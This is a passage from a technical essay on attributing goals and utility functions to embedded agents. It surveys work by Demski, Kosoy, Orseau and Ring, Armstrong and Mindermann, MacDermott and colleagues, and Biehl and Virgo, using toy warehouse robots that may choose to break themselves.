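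The agent with the button can now evaluate its situation too. Say it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. The expected utility is 0 at the start. After three days without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button has fallen to 1/9 and its expected utility to about −7.8. It can update these numbers every day without ever settling whether the string is all zeros. (Such an agent would in fact press the button at once, since that is worth 10.)

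*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* makes a related case for this framework. It requires that a framework let an agent represent every proposition it can entertain, including those about itself, without making it consider events it thinks impossible. The second requirement suits an embedded agent that is certain it won't break itself, since the formula leaves the utility of a probability-zero event undefined. It suits an observer less well, because they may want to know how the agent would have judged breaking itself.

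The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy accepts that the problem with particles is real, but in a review of Demski's essay she argues that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework offers only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their utilities. She also thinks that utility functions can be kept, because an agent's utility can depend on the world as described in the agent's own ontology, meaning the kinds of things used to define its goals, such as people or paperclips. Microscopic physics comes in later, as a more detailed model of how those things behave.

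Kosoy isn't convinced that we need uncomputable utility functions, and she shows that moving to events does not always make them manageable. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random by tossing coins, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. Any given day is easy to simulate. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is Chaitin's constant, which no program can calculate to arbitrary accuracy, so an agent can't work out the expected utility that Demski's framework requires.

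Preferences like the one about the button cause another problem. If pressing it on day n earns 10 − 1/n and never pressing it earns −10, waiting one more day before pressing always earns more, so no policy is optimal. Demski answers that he wants to allow for every coherent preference, because people may have some like this. He doubts that any fixed set of concepts captures how people value things, since people move between different ways of describing the world and may never finish reconciling them. He has also conceded that his essay conflated several points and set up "a false dichotomy for illustration".

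The dispute doesn't stop the observer from describing outcomes in terms of work, rest and damage, because neither Demski nor Kosoy thinks that an embedded agent's utility has to be about particles. But the simulation's code doesn't specify which larger-scale description to use, so the observer has to supply one.

### One program, two goals

Suppose two robots in a warehouse run the same code that makes each one collect as much charge as it can for itself. There is one spare battery. The first robot tries to bring about a world where the first robot has the battery, and the second robot tries to prevent that. If utility is a function of world states, the two robots have different utility functions even though their code is identical.

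The difference comes from the word "itself". The code might represent "itself" as an instruction to read a charge meter, and that instruction reads a different meter in each robot. An observer therefore needs to know which machine is running the code to derive a utility function over world states from it. If we instead let utility depend on each robot's own history of meter readings, both robots have the same utility function, though they still compete.

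"Itself" could also refer to anything that runs this code. The two robots would then share a goal, and either might give the battery to the other if the other could use it better. If one robot wrecks its own motor to free a battery for its copy, it has damaged itself for another agent's benefit if the agent is the body, but if the agent is the code, it has given up one motor to improve its position elsewhere. An observer who watched only a single robot that never meets its copy couldn't tell which description to use.

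### No procedure works for every program

Even when the boundary, identity and outcomes are settled, no general method can determine a program's future behaviour from its code. The proof for self-damage assumes that the robot has unlimited memory and could run forever. For any computation C, we can write a robot program R that runs C one step at a time, choosing WORK at each step, and chooses BREAK if C halts. So R breaks itself if and only if C halts.

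Suppose a procedure D could correctly determine, for any robot program, whether it would ever choose BREAK. Then anyone could find out whether C halts by writing R and giving it to D. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every computation, whether it halts, so D can't exist.

A more direct argument is that if D existed, someone could write a robot program that runs D on its own code and then does the opposite of what D predicts. The program works forever if D predicts that it will break itself, and breaks itself if D predicts that it never will, so D is wrong either way.

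The same construction applies to attributing utility functions. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each step of WORK, the only optimal behaviour is to work forever. R works forever if and only if C never halts, so no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour maximises earnings.

An observer can still confirm that a program breaks itself by running it until it does, but can't in general confirm that it never will. If someone picks C at random by tossing coins, the chance that R ever breaks itself is also uncomputable, and is the same constant as in Kosoy's example. The observer can find better lower bounds on this chance by running more programs for longer, but can't calculate how close they are to the true value.

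Real machines have limits that the proof leaves out. An observer who only needs to know whether a robot will break within 1,000 steps can simulate 1,000 steps. A deterministic program that receives no input and has m bits of memory, counting everything in it that can change, has at most 2ᵐ possible states. If it hasn't broken itself within 2ᵐ steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever without breaking itself. Checking this takes at most 1,024 steps with 10 bits, but could take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps with 300 bits, which is tiny for a modern computer's memory.

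The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs. If a program can't rewrite itself and none of its lines issues the BREAK command, the observer knows that it will never choose BREAK. A checking procedure can be reliable if it may answer "don't know", and a designer can use only programs that pass the check. But the observer has to work with a program that somebody else wrote, which may not pass.

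### Choosing only the first state

Orseau and Ring's proposal removes the boundary after the first step. It extends their survival agent model, in which the environment stores the agent's code and a separate device runs it.

Orseau and Ring first move the agent's memory into the environment as well. The environment can then read and write any part of that memory, so separate channels for actions and observations are unnecessary. Next, they have the environment run the agent's code too, so the agent gets only as much computing time as the environment provides.

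What remains is a series of states π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, where πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step t. Its value is

V(π₁, …, πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁, …, πₜ₋₁) · [ γₜ · u(π₁, …, πₜ) + V(π₁, …, πₜ) ]

The sum is over every possible next state πₜ, and ρ is the probability of each one given everything before it. The function u assigns each history of states a utility between 0 and 1, and the weights γₜ add up to 1. The best agent is the highest-value initial state π₁ that fits within a fixed number of bits. Without this limit, the best initial program might be infinitely long.

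The programmer chooses π₁, and that is the only choice in this formula. Everything later, including what we would call the agent's decisions, is the environment running, and self-damage is an ordinary change of state.

Orseau and Ring give the example of an agent made of cells on a grid, where simple rules update every cell at each step. The agent has a "heart", a particular pattern of cells, and u is 1 as long as the pattern survives. Moving shapes called gliders can come in from outside and destroy it. Suppose that one initial program keeps the agent's arm, and the heart survives each step with probability 0.8. Another dismantles the arm to build a shield, which raises the probability to 0.9. If the following steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the program that keeps the arm scores about 0.67 and the one that dismantles it scores about 0.82.

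Orseau and Ring warn that the boundary between the agent and its environment may blur or disappear as soon as they interact. The heart might drift away from its original cells. From then on, πₜ is best understood as the part of the world that u evaluates, and the theorist may extend it to the whole world. The agent's persistence then doesn't need to be established, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the agent still exists. The theorist's u also doesn't have to appear anywhere in the agent's program.

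An agent in this model can in principle predict that people will upgrade its code, which AIXI and the Gödel machine can't do. But when the environment can read the agent's code, no agent does well in every environment, because for any agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that we know little about ρ, which has to describe the universe we live in.

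The formula finds the best program for a given u, but in utility attribution the observer has a program and wants to find u. Reversing the formula brings back the trivial utility function. If u is 1 whenever π₁ is the program in question and 0 otherwise, that program is the only optimal one, whatever happens to it later.

### Which computations the world runs

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, is an attempt to locate an agent by finding where its code runs. It describes the physical world without labelled inputs and outputs, but it still treats the agent's program as a rule that turns a history of actions and observations into an action. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the underlying view is that what exists depends on which computations the universe carries out.

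The theory starts from a joint belief about physics and computation. A "computational universe" is a list of results for every computation under consideration, such as 7 × 9 = 63 or "given this history, the robot's program outputs WORK". Some lists contain wrong answers, because nobody knows all the right ones in advance. A function called the bridge transform adds to the joint belief a set α of computational universes compatible with what physically happens. A computation counts as running if it has the same result in every universe in α. If 7 × 9 were 63 in one universe in α and 42 in another, nothing in the physical world could depend on the answer, so nobody could have worked it out on a calculator or by laying out seven rows of nine tiles.

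Suppose an observer doesn't know whether the robot's program outputs WORK or BREAK, but knows that the shelves will be full if it outputs WORK and empty if it outputs BREAK. If the shelves are full, α can't include the universe in which the program outputs BREAK, so the program must have run. If the shelves would be full either way, α can include both universes, and the observer can't conclude that the program ran.

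In an intermediate case, the shelves might be full with probability 0.9 if the program outputs WORK and 0.3 if it outputs BREAK. For an observer with no prior view about the output, the theory says the probability that the program is not running can be at most 1 minus the difference between these two numbers, or 0.4.

This gives a way to tell a burnt-out motor from a wiped program. If only the motor has burnt out, the program is still running, because the controller's circuits still depend on what the program outputs. A wipe ends that dependence. The observer has to include the circuits in the description of the physical world to see this difference, because the robot rests and the shelves look the same in both cases. A more detailed description can reveal that more programs are running.

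It also avoids an odd feature of agents like AIXI, which treat their inputs as basic. Such an agent may take seriously the idea that physics will change if every pixel of its camera turns the same colour, because that event is very simple to describe in terms of pixels. The event is extremely complicated to describe in terms of physics, so a physicalist agent would give the idea little credence.

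The main objection to the theory is that it only allows agents to have goals for which running more computations is never worse, a restriction called the monotonicity principle. The restriction comes from the combination of two features. The original bridge transform never rules out that every computation runs, since a closer look might always reveal more computations, and an infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of probability assignments and prepares for the worst of them.

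If all the value in a world depends on the computations it runs, then destroying everything is the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world can never make things worse. These consequences are strange because people can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing.

The principle affects whether an agent would damage itself. Suppose a selfish robot, whose utility depends only on its own experiences, loses 1 unit of utility at each of three steps. If BREAK wiped its program at the first step and the missing steps counted as 0, its total would be −1 rather than the −3 it would get by staying intact, so it would break itself. Martin and colleagues described agents of this kind. But the original construction for selfish agents treats a life that ends early as if it had continued in the worst possible way. The total is then −3 either way, and the robot gains nothing by breaking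 itself. Because the theory rules out an agent that would rather stop running than go on, it assumes part of what was supposed to be discovered through the ability thesis.

Kosoy has found the principle hard to defend. One possible defence is that humans do not have the preferences of a perfect physicalist. Another is that an agent can never be sure death is the end, so a preference for dying might be a belief about what comes afterwards. A third is to accept the principle's consequences.

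*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* changes the mathematics instead, by defining a "conservative" bridge transform that starts from the possibilities in which the sets α are as large as the physical facts allow. Roughly, this treats a computation as not running unless something in the physical world depends on it. The agent can then prefer that some computations, including its own, not run. However, keeping only the largest sets can break the rule that a more detailed description of the world gives more definite beliefs about what runs in it, and that rule may matter for learning.

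Either transform can help an observer find where a known program runs, but the observer has to supply the program, its possible actions and observations, and the goal. An observer who wants to infer the goal needs a way to compare candidate goals. One attempt at this is Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence, which scores a program against a given utility function.

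## Choosing among the utility functions that fit a program

Even when an observer knows which parts of a program are its observations and which are its actions, many utility functions still fit it. Two robots show why it matters which one the observer chooses. Both work in a warehouse whose owner pays 10 to any robot that chooses BREAK at the first step. As before, each step of WORK earns 1. Both robots choose BREAK, collect the 10 and rest for the remaining two steps, but they do it for different reasons:

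- The paid robot wants as much money as possible and knows that BREAK will leave it unable to work. It prefers 10 to the 3 it could earn by working.
- The mistaken robot cares only about what it earns by working. It thinks there is a 0.9 chance that BREAK is an upgrade that doubles its later earnings, and a 0.1 chance that BREAK is fatal. It therefore expects 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from BREAK and 3 from working throughout.

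The two robots have identical histories, so nobody can tell from the histories alone which robot is which. But an observer who wants to help a robot get what it wants should leave the paid robot alone and stop the mistaken one.

### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent as a pair made up of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes any reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all the agent's rationality, errors and biases. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The paid robot and the mistaken robot have different rewards and different planners, but both pairs produce the same behaviour.

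"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any policy π, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. More observation doesn't help identify the reward function, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows how the environment works and what the agent would do in every state.

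This matters to anyone who acts on a guess about R. Regret is the gap between the reward a policy gets and the most any policy could get. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy a helper follows, some reward function the helper can't rule out gives that policy at least half of the greatest possible regret.

The same problem arises when something interferes with an agent partway through its life. Suppose BREAK wipes a robot's program, and the robot then rests. An observer can say that the robot is still rational and now values rest, or that it still values earnings but its planner no longer works toward them. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar case, in which a machine manipulates a person. They suggest a definition based on regret, under which the machine has overridden the person's reward function if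 it puts her in a situation where her own policy does badly by that function. By this standard, whether the wipe harmed the robot depends on which reward function we attribute to it.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle the matter

A natural response is to choose the simplest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by K, the same shortest-program length that AIXI uses. They then show that three unhelpful pairs are always among the simplest:

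| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the paid robot |
|---|---|---|
| Always return π | 0 for everything | It wants nothing and acts by reflex |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action that π takes | It wants to do exactly what it does |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action that π takes | It hates what it does and always chooses the worst option |

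Applying p to R in any compatible pair gives π, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than π. Each pair in the table consists of π and a few short instructions, so none is much longer than π. Suppose π takes 1,000 bits, and neither the instruction to apply p to R nor the instructions in any of the table's pairs take more than 20. Then every compatible pair takes at least 980 bits, and the three in the table take at most 1,020.

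We also can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of any reward function and then does what p would do with the result. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so a robot that wants money and plans well behaves just like one that hates money and plans as badly as possible. The second description is only a few bits longer than the first, because it only adds two sign reversals.

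These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which a single symbol represents the intended pair. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which basic operations like reversing a sign are short. They also consider penalizing computing time, but the reflex planner takes about as long to run as π does, so the penalty doesn't exclude it. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because an observer can meet that requirement by using the reflex pair in some states and the second pair in the table in others.

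They also argue that the pair people would consider reasonable for a human is more complex than these three. Such a pair has to specify the size of every bias, and people disagree about what is rational even in the Allais paradox. This claim is a conjecture, and it is less convincing for our two robots, whose goals and beliefs take only a few lines to write. But even if the intended pair is as short as the others, its length is no reason to prefer it.

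Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about each other's goals must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions. An example would be that people usually aren't trying to do as badly as possible.

### Goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy's measure asks for more than a simple explanation. It asks whether the policy is much more complex than the goal and beliefs that explain it. A policy π has a goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a utility function U and a prior ζ such that, for every policy π′,

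if E(U | ζ, π′) ≥ E(U | ζ, π), then K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + K(U) + g

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ζ is the prior, the agent's initial beliefs about its environment.
- E(U | ζ, π) is the utility that π can expect according to those beliefs.
- ζ₀ is a standard prior that gives more weight to simpler environments, much as AIXI does.
- D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) is a measure of how far ζ is from ζ₀, which Kosoy uses as the complexity of the agent's beliefs.
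- K(U) and K(π′) are the complexities of the utility function and the rival policy.

Any policy that does at least as well as π must be at least g bits more complex than the beliefs and the utility function together. This includes π itself, so g is at most K(π) − K(U) − D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ).

A trivial utility function contains the whole policy, so K(U) is about the same as K(π) and g is at most about 0. A constant utility function also fails, because a program that rests forever does just as well as π and is very short. The third pair in the table doesn't qualify either, because Kosoy's definition depends only on how well a policy does. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this restriction is a normative assumption about the planner.

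In an online discussion, a commenter objected that any policy can be turned into a reward function that rewards the agent for following it. This adds only a few bits, and anything that shortens the reward function also shortens the policy, so it seemed that a policy could never be much more complex than its utility function. Kosoy replied that this is true of the function built from the policy, which is why it scores about 0, but not of every utility function. A policy counts as intelligent if some other utility function explains it and is much simpler than the policy.

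If complexity is measured only by length, though, a perfect chess player's policy is hardly more complex than the rules and the goal. The player may need an enormous amount of computation, but "work out every line of play and choose the best move" is a short instruction. To deal with this, Kosoy proposed a measure that also counts the time and memory needed to construct the policy and to run it. For a trained program, these two stages roughly correspond to training and use. Kosoy later concluded that length alone can work if the agent is uncertain enough. No program can compute ζ₀ exactly, so the best policy for such a prior may have no program, and g can be infinite.

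Kosoy's further claim that nobody can cheat by hiding the policy in the prior is less clear. A prior could give probability 0.999 to a world that ruins the agent as soon as it departs from one arbitrary policy, and 0.001 to ζ₀. Its distance from ζ₀ would be at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however complicated the policy is. With a discount factor of 0.999, any policy that does as well as the arbitrary one must copy it for about 6,900 steps. If coin tosses determined the actions in those steps, the arbitrary policy would get a high score even though it achieves nothing in particular.

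### Do intelligent agents have well-defined goals?

Kosoy conjectured that intelligent agents have well-defined priors and utility functions. Formally, suppose a policy scores at least g under two explanations, (U, ζ) and (Ũ, ζ̃). The conjecture is that if g is large enough, the best policy for the second explanation is also nearly the best for the first. If this is true, someone who helped the agent based on the wrong explanation would do little harm.

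Kosoy presented the conjecture as opposed to Armstrong's view that nobody can deduce preferences from behaviour alone. A commenter pointed out that two different utility functions could still have the same best policy, so the conjecture wouldn't let an observer identify U. Kosoy answered that the aim is to produce behaviour that serves U, which doesn't always require knowing what U is. Kosoy came to think that the formal statement was false, but left open that another version might be true.

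The conjecture wouldn't apply to our two robots. The policy "BREAK, then rest" takes only a few bits to write down, and g can't exceed K(π), so neither explanation can score more than a few bits. More complex robots with the same behaviour could also be explained by either a utility function that values the payment or a mistaken prior that BREAK is an upgrade. The measure would favour whichever explanation had the shorter description, but description length is weak evidence about which one is true.

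### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues ask a different question, which is whether a system is better described as an agent or as a device that reacts mechanically to its inputs. They start by giving each description a probability of 1/2. They then use Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the average probability of the observed actions over a range of possible goals, and M_device is the average over a range of mechanical rules.

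They assume that an agent takes one of its best actions with probability 1 − ε and otherwise errs at random. Since the observer doesn't know ε, they average over all its possible values. If k of an agent's T actions are best for some goal, and there is only one best action among A at each step, the probability of its actions given that goal is

1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, k) × 1/(A − 1)^(T − k)

where C(T, k) is the number of ways of choosing k steps out of T.

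In 2018, they tested the method on paths through a small grid with four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. The mechanical rules depended only on the last move and what was in front of the system. The table shows minus the natural logarithm of each average probability, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
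| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A slow path still counted as the work of an agent, because the blue balloon was hard to reach by accident. For the path that changed direction, the model let an agent switch goals at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Without goal switching, the agent description scored 92.1 and lost to the device description. The same technique could cover a robot that rewrites its utility function, if it does so rarely.

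The method treats errors as random, which is a problem if an agent keeps making the same mistake. Suppose an observer watches a robot for ten runs, repairing it and resetting its memory after each one, and sees it choose BREAK at the first step every time. The observer considers two goals, money of any kind and money from work, and one type of device, which chooses each action with some fixed but unknown probability.

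| Description | Probability of ten BREAKs |
|---|---|
| Wants money of any kind | 1/11 |
| Wants money from work, with random errors | 1/11 × 1/1,024 |
| Device | 1/66 |

The probability that the robot is an agent is 0.75, and the goal of getting money of any kind is 1,024 times as likely as the goal of getting money from work. This result is right for the paid robot but wrong for the mistaken one, which repeats its error because it has the same false belief each time. The general version of the method could correct this by letting an observer attribute uncertain beliefs to the agent, but the observer would have to include the robot's false belief among the possibilities.

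The comparison also depends on how the observer measures complexity. If the possible devices include every program, they include one that reads in a goal and works out the best actions, so describing an agent as a device is never much more complex than describing it as an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting computing time as part of a device's complexity. But the agent description's planning time isn't counted, so everything might then look like an agent, and they suggest an extra penalty on complex goals to compensate. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that the original tests used only small gridworlds.

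### How well a utility function predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. For a single decision, they predict action d in situation s with probability

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

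where the sum is over all available actions d′. The number β represents how reliably the system pursues U. If β is 0, it chooses at random, and as β grows, it almost always picks the best action. Among all policies that achieve the same expected utility, the one in this formula is the most random, so it adds as few other assumptions as possible. The maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, of a policy π is

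MEG = max over β of E_π[ log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

where n is the number of available actions. For a series of decisions, they add up the differences.

In their example, a mouse can move left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse always moves towards the cheese, its MEG is log 2, or about 0.69. If it does so with probability 0.8, the best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8, and its MEG is about 0.19. MEG is always 0 if the system's decisions can't affect U.

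MacDermott and colleagues note that any such measure has to deal with trivial utility functions, either by penalising complexity or by not letting utility depend on the system's own actions. They take the second approach. Kosoy's instrumental reward functions are similarly restricted, and are meant to describe agents that optimise the state of the environment rather than an arbitrary function of their own behaviour. These functions can't reward an agent for following a policy exactly unless the environment keeps some record of what the agent did. But BREAK leaves a lasting record, so they can still reward a robot for being broken.

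#### What MEG implies about the two robots

We can apply MEG to the two robots by considering only the first decision and valuing each action by the most utility the robot could get after it.

| Assumed goal and belief | WORK | REST | BREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money of any kind, true belief | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Money from work, true belief | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Money from work, the mistaken robot's belief | 3 | 2 | 3.6 |

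All three rows give BREAK the maximum MEG of log 3, or about 1.10. BREAK is the *worst* action in the second row, but β can be negative, so a system that reliably does as badly as possible scores as highly as one that does as well as possible. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that an observer could make the score negative for a system that does worse than chance. That would rule out the second row but leave the other two tied.

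By one of their theorems, if a system's decisions affect an outcome T only through some intermediate variables S, the system is at least as goal-directed towards S as towards T. For example, an agent that is goal-directed towards next week's events must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow's. The theorem applies to the breakable robot's complete future condition, including what it has earned, because everything the robot brings about later depends on that condition. It doesn't apply to the robot's abilities alone, which limits the support it gives the ability thesis. S has to carry all of the influence on T, and the number of action sequences still open doesn't, since it is the same after WORK as after REST.

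#### Tests and later measures

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a 4-by-10 grid where an agent walks to a goal beside a cliff while wind sometimes blows it off course. They widened the goal from one square to four and measured the best policy at each size. They also searched for a utility function over the agent's position that predicted the policy well.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the real goal | MEG for the best function found |
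|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Reaching a wide goal is weaker evidence that an agent was trying to reach it, because more policies succeed. The agent always went to the nearest part of the goal, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the real goal did. (The search can miss the best function, which is why its figure for one square is below that of the real goal.) An observer who chose the most predictive utility function would therefore have attributed to the agent a narrower goal than it had.

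In another test, policies that made a random error on one step in ten scored only 2.4 for the real goal. One likely reason is that π_β makes serious errors less often than minor ones, while these policies made all errors equally often. By the same reasoning, a single accidental BREAK could lower a robot's score more than many wasted steps.

MEG also covers only the situations the system reaches. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ at the first step and so reach different situations. An observer can learn from only one decision if a robot breaks itself immediately, but from three if it stays intact.

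Researchers have since applied related measures to language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well a model does with how well it would do if it fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means random performance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the best tower, but it can still get a high score if it fully uses the abilities it has.

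A robot that chose at random would earn about 0.7 from work on average. The mistaken robot earns 0, so its score for working would be negative, even though earning money from work is its only goal. But if the observer counts the robot's false belief as a limit on its capabilities, the robot did the best it could. So the observer has to decide whether the robot was mistaken before using the score.

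*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) scores agents in two simpler ways, by the proportion of runs that reach the goal and by the average proportion of actions that are optimal. The second score can fail to reflect self-damage. If the goal is to earn money from work, a robot that chooses BREAK and then rests twice gets 2/3, because resting is the best a broken robot can do. A robot that works twice and then rests also gets 2/3, but it earns 2 from work instead of 0.

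### Reading beliefs from internal states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look at a machine's internal states, whereas the methods described so far use only its behaviour. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent's rewards depend on a hidden state of the world, which the agent can only infer from its observations.

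In their framework, an observer proposes a POMDP and an interpretation map ψ, which assigns a belief about the hidden state to each internal state of the machine. The proposal has to pass two tests. If the machine moves from internal state m to m′ after input i, then for every hidden state h′,

ψ(h′ | m′) = P(h′, i | m) / P(i | m)

where the probabilities on the right come from the proposed POMDP and the belief at m. This means that the machine's beliefs must change as Bayes' rule requires. And in every internal state, the machine must take the action that is best for the belief ψ assigns to that state.

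The beliefs have to be consistent, but they don't have to be true. The framework can therefore describe the mistaken robot without treating its behaviour as random error. Suppose a warning light comes on with probability 0.8 if BREAK is fatal and 0.2 if it is an upgrade. The robot's initial internal state represents a 0.9 chance of an upgrade. If it sees the light before its first action, its new internal state must represent a chance of

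0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

BREAK is then worth about 2.8 to it, so the robot must switch to WORK. If it still chooses BREAK, this interpretation is wrong.

Biehl and Virgo show that machines of this kind exist by building one from a known solution to a textbook POMDP. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1 representing the probability of one of two hidden states. It takes one action if the number is below 0.1188 and the other if it isn't.

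The two tests alone don't exclude trivial interpretations. For any deterministic machine, an observer can suppose that the hidden state of the world is a copy of the machine's internal state, that the machine always knows this hidden state, and that the reward is 1 for the action the machine takes in it. This interpretation passes both tests, so the observer still needs to restrict the possible POMDPs, for example to ones in which the hidden state describes the warehouse.

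The tests are also so strict that a machine fails them if it only approximates Bayes' rule. But they allow a machine to do anything after an input that has probability 0 according to the interpretation. A robot that was certain BREAK was an upgrade would consider it impossible to find itself broken, so the tests would not restrict what it did if that happened.

### Evidence that would tell the robots apart

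To distinguish the two robots, an observer has to see them in situations where their goals and beliefs lead to different actions.

| Before the first step, the observer | Paid robot | Mistaken robot |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | BREAK | BREAK |
| Withdraws the offer of 10 | WORK | BREAK |
| Lowers the offer to 2 | WORK | BREAK |
| Turns on the warning light | BREAK | WORK |
| Has repaired it after an earlier BREAK, with its memory intact | BREAK | WORK |

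The last row assumes that the offer is open again and that the mistaken robot learns from experience. Together, these results strongly suggest that the first robot breaks itself for the money and the second does so because of a false belief.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because the table only shows more of each robot's policy. An observer could say that the second robot has true beliefs and values BREAK at 3.6 until a warning light comes on, and at 0 afterwards. To treat the light as correcting a mistake, we have to assume that a warning changes what a robot believes rather than what it wants. This is a normative assumption, though most people would accept it.

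Simplicity can give this assumption some support. The robot might also stop choosing BREAK after reading a manual or watching another robot break. One false belief explains all these cases, whereas a utility function needs a separate clause for each. But simplicity doesn't rule out the reflex planner, which returns the robot's policy and can use the shortest program for it, even if that program calculates beliefs and expected earnings.

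A program's code may help us choose among the utility functions that fit its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is acting as if his is even stronger. She may want to win his money, or she may want him to win so that he will like her. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 1/2. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* 1/2. Both programs call in this situation, but the first program's code suggests that Alice wants to win, and the second's suggests that she wants to lose.

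This evidence depends on understanding the code correctly, since a variable named "chance of winning" might represent something else. An observer can check by changing the cards and seeing whether the number responds correctly, which is close to what Biehl and Virgo's first test requires. The paid robot should have a number that tracks the size of the offer and affects whether it chooses BREAK. The mistaken robot should have one that falls when the warning light comes on.

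If a program keeps its goal in a separate module, the observer can also replace the goal and see what the rest of the program does with the new one. This gives direct evidence about the planner, because a planner is defined by what it would do with every reward function, and its ordinary behaviour shows only what it does with one.

Some programs contain neither a goal nor a belief that an observer could find this way. A robot's entire code might be the rule "choose BREAK unless the warning light is on". An observer who changed only the offer or the light could not tell it from the mistaken robot. But it has no estimate of what BREAK does, so if there was a mistake, the programmer may have made it.
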